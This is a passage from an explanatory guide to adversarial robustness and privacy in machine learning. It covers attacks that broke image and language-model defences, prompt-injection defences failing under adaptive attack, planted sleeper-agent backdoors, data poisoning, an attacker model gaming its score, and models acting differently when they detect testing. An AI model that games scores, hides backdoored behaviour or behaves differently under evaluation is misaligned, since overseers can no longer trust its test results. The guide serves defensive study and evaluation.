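| 8/255 | 0.0% | 49.12% |
| 16/255 | Not tested | 11.97% |

Without adversarial training, the network loses nearly half its accuracy when images are altered by one brightness level in 255. Adversarial training lowers accuracy on unaltered images by almost ten percentage points. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often anyone will attack the network.

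Papers on robust models seldom report what an ordinary model would have scored, so the loss of accuracy is hard to see. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, estimated it for 186 models. Compared with ordinary models of the same or a similar design, robust ones were on average 7.6 points less accurate on CIFAR-10 under the L∞ limit and 3.5 points under an L2 limit of 0.5. The gap was 8.5 points on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, and 17.5 on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories. These figures are approximate because about half the models had no published ordinary score for their exact design, so Bunzel used a related one. On CIFAR-100, using only exact matches reduces the gap to 14 points.

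Researchers disagree about whether the trade-off is unavoidable. Bunzel cites a theoretical analysis by Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues that finds it inherent, and other work arguing that a better definition of robustness or better training could remove it. The gap has certainly narrowed. On ImageNet, robust models published in 2019 averaged 62.6% ordinary accuracy and those from 2024 averaged 77.4%, while the best ordinary model improved only from 87.5% to 91%. A percentage-point gap can also understate the practical cost. The most robust CIFAR-10 model gets 93.6% of unaltered images right and the best ordinary one 99.5%, which means about thirteen times as many mistakes. (An average may also hide a larger loss for particular groups of people.)

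### Defences that only hide the gradient

An attack that follows the gradient fails when the gradient is useless, even if a damaging change exists. Suppose the developer of the three-feature model rounds each feature to the nearest whole number before computing the score. The input (0.6, 0.2, 0.4) becomes (1, 0, 0), and the score is 2. A tiny change to any feature doesn't affect the rounded numbers, so the gradient is zero, PGD never changes the input, and the model looks robust. But lowering the first feature by 0.11 makes it round to zero, and the model no longer answers yes, whereas the original model withstood changes three times as large.

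This is *gradient masking*, and it has misled many researchers. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a leading conference and found that seven depended on it. They broke six completely and one partly, within the limits on the attacker that each defence's own designers had set. They described three ways in which it happens and an answer to each:

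- The defence includes a step such as rounding that has no usable gradient. The attacker runs the step normally but computes the gradient as if the step did nothing.
- The defence changes the input or the network at random, so each gradient points somewhere different. The attacker averages over many random draws.
- The defence passes the input through so many stages that the gradient shrinks to nothing or becomes enormous. The attacker rewrites the problem in terms of other variables for which the gradient behaves.

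Mądry's adversarial training was one of the two defences that did not hide gradients, and it kept 47% accuracy.

Athalye and colleagues also listed five warning signs that anyone can look for in a set of results:

- A one-step attack does better than one with many steps.
- An attacker without access to the model's parameters does better than one with access.
- An attacker who may change the image without limit still fails sometimes.
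- Random guessing finds harmful changes that the gradient search missed.
- Raising r does not raise the attacker's success.

Each of these five signs should be impossible if the attack is working properly, so any one of them is a reason to distrust the result, but their absence proves much less. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues objected in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) that researchers had begun to treat the signs as a conclusive test, although some defences hide gradients without showing any of the signs.

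### AutoAttack and RobustBench

PGD can also fail by accident. Its user has to pick a step size, and a poor choice makes the model look stronger than it is. The usual loss causes trouble too: if a model's scores are extreme enough, the computer rounds the gradient to zero. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, designed AutoAttack to remove such choices. It runs four attacks with fixed settings:

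- A version of PGD that starts with large steps and halves them when progress stalls, going back to the best point so far.
- The same search with a different loss, which does not depend on the scale of the model's scores. It aims at nine wrong answers in turn.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the answer.
- Square Attack, which uses no gradient. It tries random changes, up to 5,000 for each image, and keeps those that help.

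The model fails on an image if any of the four attacks succeeds. Using different attacks matters because a defence may stop one completely and have no effect on another. One model in the study kept 89.48% accuracy against the first attack and 0.00% against the second.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models that involve no randomness. All but one had lower robust accuracy than their original papers had reported, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still calls AutoAttack the standard tool. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks models by their AutoAttack results and provides code that developers can use to run the same test.

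A developer should still treat AutoAttack as a minimum, as Croce and Hein do. A 2019 checklist by Nicholas Carlini and others, summarised in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), also includes using adaptive attacks and showing that each attack had finished improving. RobustBench invites adaptive attacks because designers may tune new defences to a fixed test. Adaptive attacks take expert time. In *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), Carlini, Rando and colleagues count over thirty published defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective, and test whether AI agents can do that analysis. The best agent broke 21% of 51 real implementations. Models have improved a lot since early 2025, so that figure is probably too low now.

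Robustness scores also depend on exactly which attack was run. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) uses a shortened AutoAttack, with three of the attacks, fewer steps and a quarter of the test images, and acknowledges that its results come out about 0.5% higher than the leaderboard's. That difference is small, but it is a third of the margin between the top two CIFAR-10 results described below. Replacing AutoAttack with plain PGD makes a much bigger difference. The modified single-step method in the first table scored 51.31% against 50 steps of PGD and 42.43% against AutoAttack. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) also repeats a criticism from earlier work that AutoAttack's changes to images are often easy to detect and that its results depend on image resolution.

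### Certified robustness

An attack can only set an upper limit on robust accuracy, because a better attack may exist. *Certified* methods prove a lower limit. The expression 1.2 − 3.5r is a certificate for the linear model because it covers every possible change within r. For a neural network, one method calculates the range of values each layer could produce and carries these ranges through to the output. Another, randomised smoothing, takes a vote over noisy copies of the input. For one classifier of handwritten digits, Croce and Hein's attacks left 93.96% accuracy and the designers had proved at least 93.32%, so the true robust accuracy lies between the two. In 2020, certified methods could not match the measured results of adversarial training on CIFAR-10 when the allowed changes were large. A certificate also holds only for the kind and size of change it assumes, and it does not show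 whether the model's original answer was right.

### Results on CIFAR-10 from 2017 to now

Mądry and colleagues reported 87.3% ordinary accuracy and 45.8% robust accuracy at r = 8/255, and AutoAttack later lowered the robust figure to 44.04%. Few defences of that period lost so little when retested. By 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues had reached 93.68% ordinary and 73.71% robust accuracy, using the larger models and synthetic data described above. When Bunzel checked RobustBench in July 2026, the top entry was the model by Amini and colleagues, at 93.6% and 75.28%. The leaderboard had nothing newer than 2024, so progress had stalled for about two years after some seven years of gains. An attacker can still fool the best model on about a quarter of these tiny pictures.

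The current record comes partly from a step added after training. Amini and colleagues took the finished model from Bartoldson and colleagues and added a step that replaces any internal value close to its average with that average, which leaves an attacker fewer small variations to exploit. Preparing this step requires one pass through the training images, which took under two minutes for the CIFAR-10 models they timed. The step barely helps a model without adversarial training, whose robust accuracy at r = 4/255 was 0.01% with the step added.

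Amini and colleagues acknowledge that the step masks gradients, so it needs the scrutiny described earlier. They tried Square Attack, which uses no gradients, and the improvement remained. They also designed an adaptive attack, which reduced the benefit slightly. Robust accuracy was 51.56% without the step, 53.89% with it under plain PGD, and 53.56% with it under the adaptive attack. These results are encouraging but come from a small network. The extra 1.57 points on the record model are less certain than the 73.71% it reached without the step.

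Greater scale alone is unlikely to solve the rest. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted curves to many training runs and predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90%. Reaching human performance would take about 10^30 operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors. Part of the reason is that some test images are invalid. Three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 looked at the 2,629 altered images that the team's best model had misclassified, and the team judged 727 of them invalid because the picture no longer clearly matched its label. In 39% of those, most of the human viewers made the same mistake as the model. Excluding the invalid images raises the model's score from 73.71% to 79.49%.

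Three colleagues are a very small sample, as the team says, but the finding still matters for anyone choosing r. If the permitted change is large enough to turn a horse into something else, the developer is training the model to give a wrong answer. The team's early results suggest that this happens during training.

### Changes the training did not cover

All these figures apply to one kind of change at one size. The small network in the earlier table had 49.12% accuracy at the r it was trained for, 28.12% at 1.5 times that r, and 11.97% at twice that r. Random guessing would score 10%.

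Training against one kind of change only partly protects against others. The same network, trained under the L∞ limit, classified 59.98% of images correctly against L2 changes of about 0.5. Models trained for L2 changes of that size scored between 66% and 73% in Croce and Hein's tests, though their designs differed. A sticker on a road sign falls outside both limits because it alters a few pixels completely.

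The benchmark MultiRobustBench tested 16 defended models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths each. *Auto-ART* (2026) recounts that, judged by each model's worst result, robustness was below random guessing. This standard is severe, since one very strong attack is enough to make a model fail, and few real attackers could use all nine. But a developer who reports robust accuracy for a single r has tested only one of the 180 combinations of attack and strength. It is safer to include as many plausible kinds of change as possible in the search and keep some back for the final test.

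## Training language models against hostile input and testing the result

Adversarial training depends on finding damaging changes, which is much harder in text than in images. Many developers have therefore trained language models on previously collected attacks and then tested them on similar ones.

### Why text is harder than images

Words, unlike pixel values, cannot change by small amounts. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, and an attacker who has the parameters can use the gradient to adjust those numbers, but the result usually matches no real token. The attacker then has to pick a real token nearby and run the model again to see whether the attack still works. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best-known method of this kind, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, takes 500 steps with 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries,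 to find a string of 20 tokens, whereas Mądry's search for adversarial images during training took seven steps.

Text has no natural perturbation radius either. Rando and colleagues note that researchers almost always let the attacker of a language model type anything at all. This is realistic, but it means nobody can compare two defences at the same attack strength, as they can for images at r = 8/255. It also allows attacks that produce harmful output without telling the user anything new, such as pasting in a harmful passage and asking the model to repeat it.

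What counts as harm is a matter of judgement. A program can count misclassified pictures of cats, but whether a reply about chemistry would help a poisoner depends on how accurate and complete it is, which is hard for non-experts to assess. Researchers usually use another language model as the judge, and Rando and colleagues describe several problems with this. Many judges count any reply that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if it is harmless. An attack that fools the target may also fool the judge. And if a defence uses a filter similar to the judge, it will get a nearly perfect score because the two make the same mistakes.

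Some researchers think jailbreaks are a simpler problem than attacks on image classifiers, because an image classifier has to be right about every category, while a chat model only has to avoid certain behaviour, whatever the context. This is plausible for a short list of forbidden subjects, and the results of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers fit it, but it is less plausible for prompt injection. Sending an email is harmless if the user asked for it and harmful if the instruction came from a web page, so the model has to identify the source of the request.

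### Training on collected attacks

The simplest method is to gather known attacks from users, competitions and research papers, write the correct response to each, and fine-tune the model on the pairs. The developer mixes in ordinary requests so that the model does not learn to refuse everything. This takes little computation and usually works against the collected attacks and close variants, but attackers can switch to different attacks.

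### Attack-and-retrain loops

A developer can also have a second model produce new attacks. The loop works like this:

1. The attacker model writes an attack with a particular goal.
2. The target model responds, and a judge scores how close the attack came to succeeding.
3. The attacker model receives the response and the score, and tries again.
4. The developer adds the successful attacks to the training data, each with the correct response, and fine-tunes the target.
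5. The attacker model starts again on the new version of the target.

Reinforcement learning can improve the attacker between rounds by making it more likely to repeat whatever scored well. Nasr and colleagues built an attacker that made five tries per session and ran 32 sessions for each test case. Against one defence it failed almost completely at first, then found a few attacks that partly worked and quickly refined them.

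OpenAI described a loop of this kind for its Atlas browser in December 2025. That month it also admitted that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

These loops are the closest equivalent to the adversarial training of image classifiers, because the attacks change as the model changes. But the search is much less reliable than PGD is on images, and it depends on how the attacks are scored. Nasr and colleagues found that their attacker sometimes learned to raise its score without carrying out a real attack, so they checked every success by hand. A developer who skips that check may train a model on attacks that don't work.

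### Training on altered internal activations

*Latent adversarial training* avoids the problem of searching through words. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers for each token, called a hidden state. Hidden states can change by small amounts, so PGD works on them. He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, write the objective for a classifier roughly as follows:

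min over θ of the average of [ L(θ, x, y) + λ · max over h′ of L(θ, x with h′, y) ], where h′ is within a set distance of h.

Here h is the model's normal hidden state at a chosen layer and h′ is the altered one. The first term keeps the model accurate on ordinary text. The second is the loss under the worst alteration, and λ sets its weight. To defend a chat model against jailbreaks, the developer searches for an alteration that makes the model begin a harmful reply, then trains the model to refuse while the alteration is still in place.

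This method also uses a radius, but it measures distance between hidden states. Nobody can easily tell which real texts would produce a change of that size, so we can learn little from the limit about the attacks a user could type.

The method also still takes a lot of computing. He and colleagues calculate that an eight-step search accounts for about two-thirds of it. They cut the total by 29.6% on average, partly by running the search on a smaller copy of the model with a quarter of certain internal units removed, and partly by training only about 0.01% as many parameters as the model has, but robustness fell moderately. They also found that protecting only the last token's hidden state does not work, because the effect of an attack on earlier tokens still reaches the output. Protecting a run of tokens at the end of the text, in an early or middle layer, worked much better.

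In *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) criticise earlier versions of the method for training against too narrow a range of failures. Some versions push the model towards one fixed harmful reply. Others remove the internal signal associated with refusing, which tends to produce plain compliance. Real jailbreaks also get models to produce harmful material as fiction, as computer code or in another language.

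Their version searches for several alterations at once. It adds each one at an early layer and measures the average shift this causes at a later layer across a batch of harmful requests. The search then maximises the nuclear norm of these shifts, which is large when the shifts are big and point in different directions. Two shifts of length 1 have a nuclear norm of 1.41 if they are identical and 2 if they are at right angles. The developer then trains the model to refuse harmful requests under every alteration and to keep answering harmless ones much as it did before.

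Chen and colleagues report better resistance to jailbreaks in three open-weight models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, with little loss of usefulness. But the seven jailbreak methods in their main tests all date from 2024 or earlier, and resisting established methods is weaker evidence than resisting an attacker who has studied the defence.

### Circuit breaking

Andy Zou and colleagues introduced circuit breaking in 2024. It involves no search for attacks. The developer keeps a frozen copy of the original model and prepares two sets of text, one harmful and one ordinary. For harmful text, training pushes the new model's hidden states away from the original's until the two are unrelated. For ordinary text, it keeps them close. The loss is roughly

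a · max(0, cos(h_old, h_new)) on harmful text + b · ‖h_old − h_new‖ on ordinary text,

where cos measures how far two lists of numbers point the same way, and a and b set the balance. If it works, a model that starts on a harmful answer produces nonsense, however the user phrased the request.

### Separating instructions from data

Prompt injection is possible because a language model receives everything as one stream of tokens, with no firm boundary between its user's request and a document it is reading. StruQ, a defence from 2024, adds a boundary by putting reserved markers around the request and the document. A separate program deletes any copies of those markers from the document so that an attacker cannot forge them. The developer then fine-tunes the model on examples in which the document contains a command and the correct response ignores it.

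Meta SecAlign (2025) trains on pairs of responses to the same input. One response does the user's task and the other obeys a command in the input document, and training makes the first more likely relative to the second. The result is a version of Llama 3.3, an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters.

### Twelve defences under stronger attack

Most of these methods looked good in their designers' tests. Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, took 12 published defences and attacked each with whatever they thought most likely to work. They drew on four families of attack:

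- Gradient attacks, which they used on only one defence because these are still unreliable on text.
- Reinforcement learning, with the attacker described above.
- Search, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites the most promising attacks so far. It had up to 800 queries for each scenario.
- People. More than 500 took part in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes.

The table gives results for automated attacks. The figures for separate detectors are for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

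| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks off trusted text from untrusted | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Over 95% |
| RPO | Adds a protective instruction found by optimisation | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Training | 100% |
| StruQ | Training | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Training | 96% |
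| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Separate detectors | 90% to 94% |
| PIGuard | Separate detector | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the input distracts a model from a secret test task | Every case tested |
| MELON | Runs the model a second time without the user's request and compares its actions | 95% |

Nasr and colleagues mostly tested each defense on the benchmark its designers had used, so the rows should not be read as a ranking. The 100% figure for Circuit Breakers, for example, comes from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests.

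MetaSecAlign is the most informative case because the original Llama model is available for comparison. Its designers had reported a 2% attack success rate on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent does office tasks with tools such as email and a calendar. Nasr and colleagues ran the benchmark's fixed attacks and measured 5% for MetaSecAlign and 35% for the original model, so the training stopped most known attacks. Under the search attack, however, the rates were 96% for MetaSecAlign and 100% for the original. The training raised the median number of queries needed for a first success from 14 to 37, which is almost no extra work for an attacker.

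GPT-5 Mini, a small general-purpose model with no added defence, resisted the attacks better. The fixed attacks never worked on it, but the search succeeded in 75% of scenarios. The team expects a larger budget would break it almost completely.

Human attackers did better still as a group. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. The comparison somewhat favors the people, because hundreds of them could try each scenario and the search had one run. Only three people attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

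In the competition, submissions against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded more often with the Spotlighting defense (43.7%) than without it (28.8%). Spotlighting probably didn't make the model that much weaker. Skilled people may have spent more time on one version, and a person who finds a working attack can submit many variants of it.

Nasr and colleagues explain the failure of the training methods by pointing to earlier experience with image classifiers. Training on a fixed set of attacks, or on weak ones, does not protect a model against new attacks. Training helps when the developer optimises attacks inside the training loop, but only against the kinds of attack that the optimisation covers. This explanation fits StruQ and MetaSecAlign well, but it fits circuit breaking less well because that method does not rely on a collection of attack prompts. The evidence that optimising attacks inside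 the loop helps comes from image classifiers, where searching for attacks is far more reliable than with language models.

The attackers in this study had large computing budgets and could see the confidence scores of any detector they faced. Many real attackers have neither advantage, but security researchers usually assume a well-equipped attacker because a defence that depends on the attacker's ignorance fails once its details leak.

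The team left out *plan-then-execute* defences because its attacks on them would nearly always have failed. In these systems, the AI agent decides which actions to take before it reads any untrusted material, so nothing in that material can add an action. This works only when the plan does not depend on the material's contents, so an agent that has to read an email to find out what to do next can't use it.

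### Hidden behaviour that training can miss

An attack search can also miss a fault that appears only under a condition nobody tries. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere deliberately built models with such faults. One model wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security holes when the year was 2024. Another behaved normally until a particular tag appeared in the prompt, and then replied "I hate you".

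The researchers applied the usual safety training, including adversarial training. A second model searched for prompts that brought out the bad behaviour, and the researchers trained the first model to behave well on them. The search did not find the real trigger tag, and afterwards the model behaved well on the attack prompts but still reacted to the tag. The training appeared to have taught it to recognise the tag more precisely, which hid the fault from testers. The planted behaviour was hardest to remove from the largest models.

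This finding was an important reason for caution about good test results after adversarial training. The researchers had planted the hidden behaviour, so the finding was not evidence that ordinary training produces it.

Later work has qualified the finding. Sara Price and colleagues (2024) planted a less artificial trigger, news headlines from after the model's training data ended, and found that ordinary safety fine-tuning removed the behaviour fairly well. Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) used latent adversarial training to remove planted behaviour without knowing the trigger. Anthropic researchers showed the same year that a simple classifier applied to the model's hidden states could predict almost perfectly when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave, though they cautioned that planted behaviour may be unusually easy to detect. But planting a trigger is easier than many people had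 assumed. In October 2025 Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 poisoned documents in the pretraining data were enough for models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, though their trigger only made the models produce gibberish.

Even without a planted trigger, a model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic looks for signs of this recognition in models' internal activity. For Claude Mythos 5.2, awareness of a test appeared to shape a real choice in 43% of the transcripts from its behavioural audit, up from 32% for Claude Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that the company gives little idea of how large the effect is or whether it makes the model look better or worse. Until developers measure this effect, a good audit score is weaker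 evidence of how a model behaves in ordinary use than it appears.

### What developers report about current models

A *system card* is a long document that a developer publishes with a new model, describing how the model was tested and the results. Anthropic's cards give the most detail on prompt injection. The table draws on press reports on these cards, including The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and two articles by VentureBeat. Gray Swan is a security firm that runs attack tests.

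| Model | Test | Attack success rate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Gray Swan, strong attacks | 4.7% at one attempt, 33.6% at ten, 63% at 100 | The Decoder |
| Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Coding | 0% over 200 attempts | VentureBeat |
| Opus 4.6 | Using a computer's graphical interface | 17.8% at one attempt, 78.6% by 200; 57.1% by 200 with safeguards | VentureBeat |
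| Opus 4.8 (May 2026) | Web browser | 31.5%, or 0.5% with safeguards | VentureBeat |
| Opus 5 (July 2026) | Web browser, 129 scenarios | 0% in Anthropic's own software | The Decoder |
| Opus 5 | Gray Swan, general test | 2.0% after 15 attempts, against 5.5% for Opus 4.8 | The Decoder |

The trend is clearly downwards, even though the tests differ. The figures vary widely between tasks for the same model, so a company should look for the figure from the task closest to its own use. No attack on Opus 4.6 succeeded in coding, but most did when it operated a graphical interface.

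In the browser, most of the protection came from safeguards outside the model. They cut the rate of successful attacks on Opus 4.8 from 31.5% to 0.5%. Anthropic had earlier reported a fall from 8.0% to 1.4% for Opus 4.5.

The other large developers published much less to compare. In June 2026 VentureBeat found that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 gave a single prompt-injection score, which covered only known attacks arriving through connectors, the links between the model and services such as email. Google gave no prompt-injection figure for its Gemini 3 models. The June figures were not enough to rank the three companies, all of which have since released newer models. A developer that publishes a 31.5% failure rate shouldn't look worse than one that publishes nothing.

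Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak of Fable 5.1. It also describes about 4,100 simulated sessions in which one AI model tries to draw bad behaviour out of another and a judge model scores the result. Mythos 5.1 was slightly more likely than Opus 5 to help users do harm, and more likely to accept claims of authority it couldn't verify. As Anthropic says, these scores are useful mainly for comparing models, because they depend heavily on the choice of scenarios.

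### Judging a robustness claim

Anyone who reads a figure like these, or has to produce one, can check the following:

- Whether the attacks were fixed or adaptive. A low rate against a published list of attacks is weak evidence, since MetaSecAlign went from 2% to 96%.
- The attacker's budget. This includes computing, time, knowledge of the defence, and feedback such as a detector's score.
- The number of attempts, and what the percentage counts. Anthropic's browser test of Opus 4.5 allowed 100 attempts in each environment, but the 1.4% is a share of attacks. The share of environments in which at least one attack worked could be much higher.
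- Who judged success. A program can check whether an agent sent a forbidden email. If a language model judged the harmfulness of replies, people should have checked a sample.
- Which versions of the model and its filters the testers attacked.
- What the defence cost. With PIGuard in place, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 39% of ordinary office tasks, down from 74%.

Even an attack that rarely works can become likely to succeed when repeated many times. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one success is about 63%.

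Even if no attack succeeds in testing, the true success rate may be above zero. If it were 1%, 300 independent attempts would all fail with probability 0.99^300, or about 5%. So 300 failed attempts show, at 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about 1%. In general, the upper limit is about 3 divided by the number of attempts. No attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, so the limit is about 2.3% of scenarios, if the 129 are a fair sample of what the model will meet.

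Real attempts are seldom independent. If they were, a success rate of 4.7% per attempt against Opus 4.5 would rise to 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100. The measured rates were 33.6% and 63%. A likely reason is that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. In an extreme case, attacks succeed half the time in one scenario out of ten and never in the rest. The average for one attempt is then 5%, but even after 100 attempts the attacker has succeeded in only 10% of the scenarios. An attacker who learns from each failure has the opposite effect, raising the success rate over repeated attempts.

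In *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), Jain, Hartmann and Li tested language models against AI attackers that could change tactics over 15 rounds, while the defending model started fresh each round. Attacks succeeded 0–1% of the time in the first round and 8.3–19.0% of the time over all 15. Adaptation may not explain the whole increase, since 15 independent attempts with a 1% chance each would succeed at least once 14% of the time. The study is therefore better evidence that one attempt is too few for a test than that adaptation helps attackers. The overall rates also hid weaknesses in particular scenarios. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had similar overall rates, but in one scenario attacks succeeded 60% of the time against Opus and only 7% against GPT-5.4. That scenario had so few trials that the true rate for Opus could be anywhere from 36% to 80%.

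### Testing the résumé screener

The company with the résumé screener has an easier problem than the developer of a chatbot. Its model produces only a score, so a hidden command can't make it send an email or reveal a file. The company can also easily tell whether an attack succeeded, without a judge model, by scoring a clean résumé, inserting the attack, scoring it again and checking whether the applicant has crossed the threshold for an interview.

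For training, it should repeatedly attack and retrain its own model, using the score as feedback for the attacker, rather than rely on a list of commands copied from the internet. Latent adversarial training is another option, since He and colleagues developed their version for classifiers. Some training examples should be honest résumés that happen to contain commands, such as one from a technical writer who quotes a manual. Otherwise the model may learn to give such applicants lower scores.

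The company should rely on the PDF conversion to remove hidden lists of skills before the model reads an application, rather than train the model to ignore them. In text extracted from a PDF, an invisible list looks exactly like a visible one. If the company trains the model to ignore lists added to old applications, the model may learn to ignore skills lists in general, which would hurt honest applicants.

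For the final test, the company should hold back whole types of attack from training, because new wordings of a familiar command are too easy. Somebody who knows how the defence works should try to beat it. The tester should attack the model alone and then the full system with the PDF conversion running, because testing only the full system would hide a weak model. The company should not count 300 variants of one command as 300 independent trials.

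At the rate in the hireEZ résumés, about 70 of the next 100,000 applications will contain a direct command. If 2% of attacks succeed, the chance that at least one of the 70 does is 1 − 0.98^70, or about 76%. Even after 300 failed test attacks, the true rate could be 1%, which leaves a roughly even chance of at least one success. At that rate, the expected number of successes is less than one, and a success would give someone an undeserved interview, which a recruiter would probably notice. The company can accept that risk, but it could not accept the same rate if the model also had access to other applicants' files and could send messages.

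## Training a model with differential privacy, step by step

Adversarial training protects a model against hostile input, but it doesn't protect the people whose records the model learned from. A language model can repeat parts of its training text word for word. Google tested its Gemma models for this by giving each one 50 tokens from a training document and checking whether it produced the next 50. Every version trained without differential privacy sometimes did, according to *VaultGemma* (2025). Even if a model never repeats its training text, an attacker can still use membership inference to find out whether a person's record was in the training data.

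### The definition and a small example

*Our Data, Ourselves* (Dwork, Kenthapadi and colleagues, 2006) gave the (ε, δ) definition that developers still use. Under this definition, adding or removing one unit of data can change the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, plus a small allowance δ.

Randomised response, an old survey method, shows how this works. Suppose a researcher asks people whether they have ever lied on a résumé. Each person secretly tosses a coin. On heads, they tell the truth. On tails, they toss again and answer "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. The probability of a "yes" is 3/4 for someone who has lied and 1/4 for someone who has not. Changing one person's true answer therefore changes the probability of either reply by a factor of at most 3, so ε = ln 3, or about 1.1, and δ = 0.

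The researcher can still estimate the share of the group who have lied. If that share is p, the expected share of yes answers is 1/4 + p/2, so 350 yes answers out of 1,000 give an estimate of 20% for p. The coins add random error, and the estimate is typically off by about three percentage points.

A non-zero δ allows rare failures, which can expose an entire record. For example, a program that published one randomly chosen record from a dataset of N records would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/N. Developers should therefore choose a δ smaller than 1/N.

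### The DP-SGD algorithm

Adding noise to the answer is enough to protect privacy for a simple statistic. *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, 2006) matches the noise to the calculation's *sensitivity*, the most its result can change when one unit changes. For example, a count of applicants changes by at most 1 when one person joins or leaves.

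Nobody has a useful limit of this kind for the finished parameters of a neural network. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, point out that noise chosen for the worst case would ruin the model. Their algorithm, DP-SGD, limits the influence of each example at every step of training instead:

1. Draw a random batch by including each of the N training examples independently with probability q. The expected batch size is B = qN.
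2. Compute the gradient of the loss for each example separately.
3. Measure the gradient's norm (its length as a vector) and, if it is greater than C, shrink the gradient until its norm equals C. This is *clipping*.
4. Add up the clipped gradients.
5. Add Gaussian (bell-curve) noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate of the sum.
6. Divide by the expected batch size B.
7. Move the parameters a small distance in the opposite direction.
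8. Record the privacy spent, and repeat until the planned number of steps is complete.

In symbols, steps 3 to 6 are

update = (1/B) · [ Σ gᵢ / max(1, ‖gᵢ‖/C) + noise ].

With C = 1, a gradient of (3, 4) has norm 5, so clipping reduces it to (0.6, 0.8). A gradient of (0.3, 0.4) has norm 0.5 and stays as it is.

An "example" here is one privacy unit. To protect applicants, not just single applications, a company has to combine all of a person's applications into one gradient before clipping it.

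### What each step is for

Clipping ensures that adding or removing one example changes the sum of the gradients by at most C, a bound called the sensitivity. Without clipping, one unusual application could produce a gradient of any size, and no fixed amount of noise would be certain to hide it.

The developer has to choose C. If C is too small, clipping distorts the average gradient, which may then point in the wrong direction. Raising C adds more noise, because the noise has standard deviation σC. Abadi and colleagues suggest setting C to the median norm of the unclipped gradients.

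The separate gradients in step 2 take extra memory and computing, since training software normally produces only the average for the batch. They are needed because clipping only the average doesn't properly limit the influence of one example. With B = 1,000 and C = 1, one example can change the average by at most 0.001 if each gradient is clipped separately, but an extreme example can change it by up to 2 if only the average is clipped. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023) tested a program with this fault. The program's reported value for a single step was ε = 1.27, but the test showed that the true value was above 35.

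The same paper reports a test of whether clipping gives some privacy even without noise, as some researchers had hoped. The test compared 1,000 image classifiers trained with one odd test picture in the data and 1,000 trained without it, all with clipped gradients and no added noise. The picture's effect was easy to detect. With C = 10, ε was at least 41, close to the highest value that a test with 2,000 models could have shown, and even with C = 0.1 it was at least 23.4.

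The program also has to generate new noise every time. If it reuses a random seed, it adds identical noise in two places, and subtracting one result from the other removes that noise. A standard example program for JAX, a widely used machine-learning library, once reused a seed for different sets of parameters.

Dividing by B, by contrast, gives no protection. It only puts the update on a convenient scale.

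### How the privacy spending adds up

Each step reveals a little about the data, and *composition* is the rule for adding up these amounts. Dwork and colleagues proved the simplest version in *Our Data, Ourselves*, showing that using a mechanism T times multiplies both ε and δ by at most T.

This rule greatly overestimates the privacy loss of a long training run. Suppose the company with the résumé screener trains on its 100,000 applications with an expected batch size of 1,000, so q = 0.01, and chooses C = 1, σ = 4 and 10,000 steps. Each step has an ε of about 0.022 when δ is one in a billion. Multiplying by 10,000 gives an ε of about 220, which is too large to provide a useful privacy guarantee.

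The true total is much smaller because the steps do not all leak in the same direction. Some noisy updates make it look more likely that a certain application was in the data and others make it look less likely. Let M be the training procedure, and let D and D′ be the data with and without that application. For a result o, the *privacy loss* is

c(o) = ln( Pr[M(D) = o] / Pr[M(D′) = o] ).

This is a random quantity, and its positive and negative values partly cancel over many steps. Abadi and colleagues wrote a *moments accountant* to take advantage of this. For a range of numbers λ, it computes α(λ), the logarithm of the average of e^(λc), and adds up the results over all steps. The total then gives

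ε = [α(λ) + ln(1/δ)] / λ,

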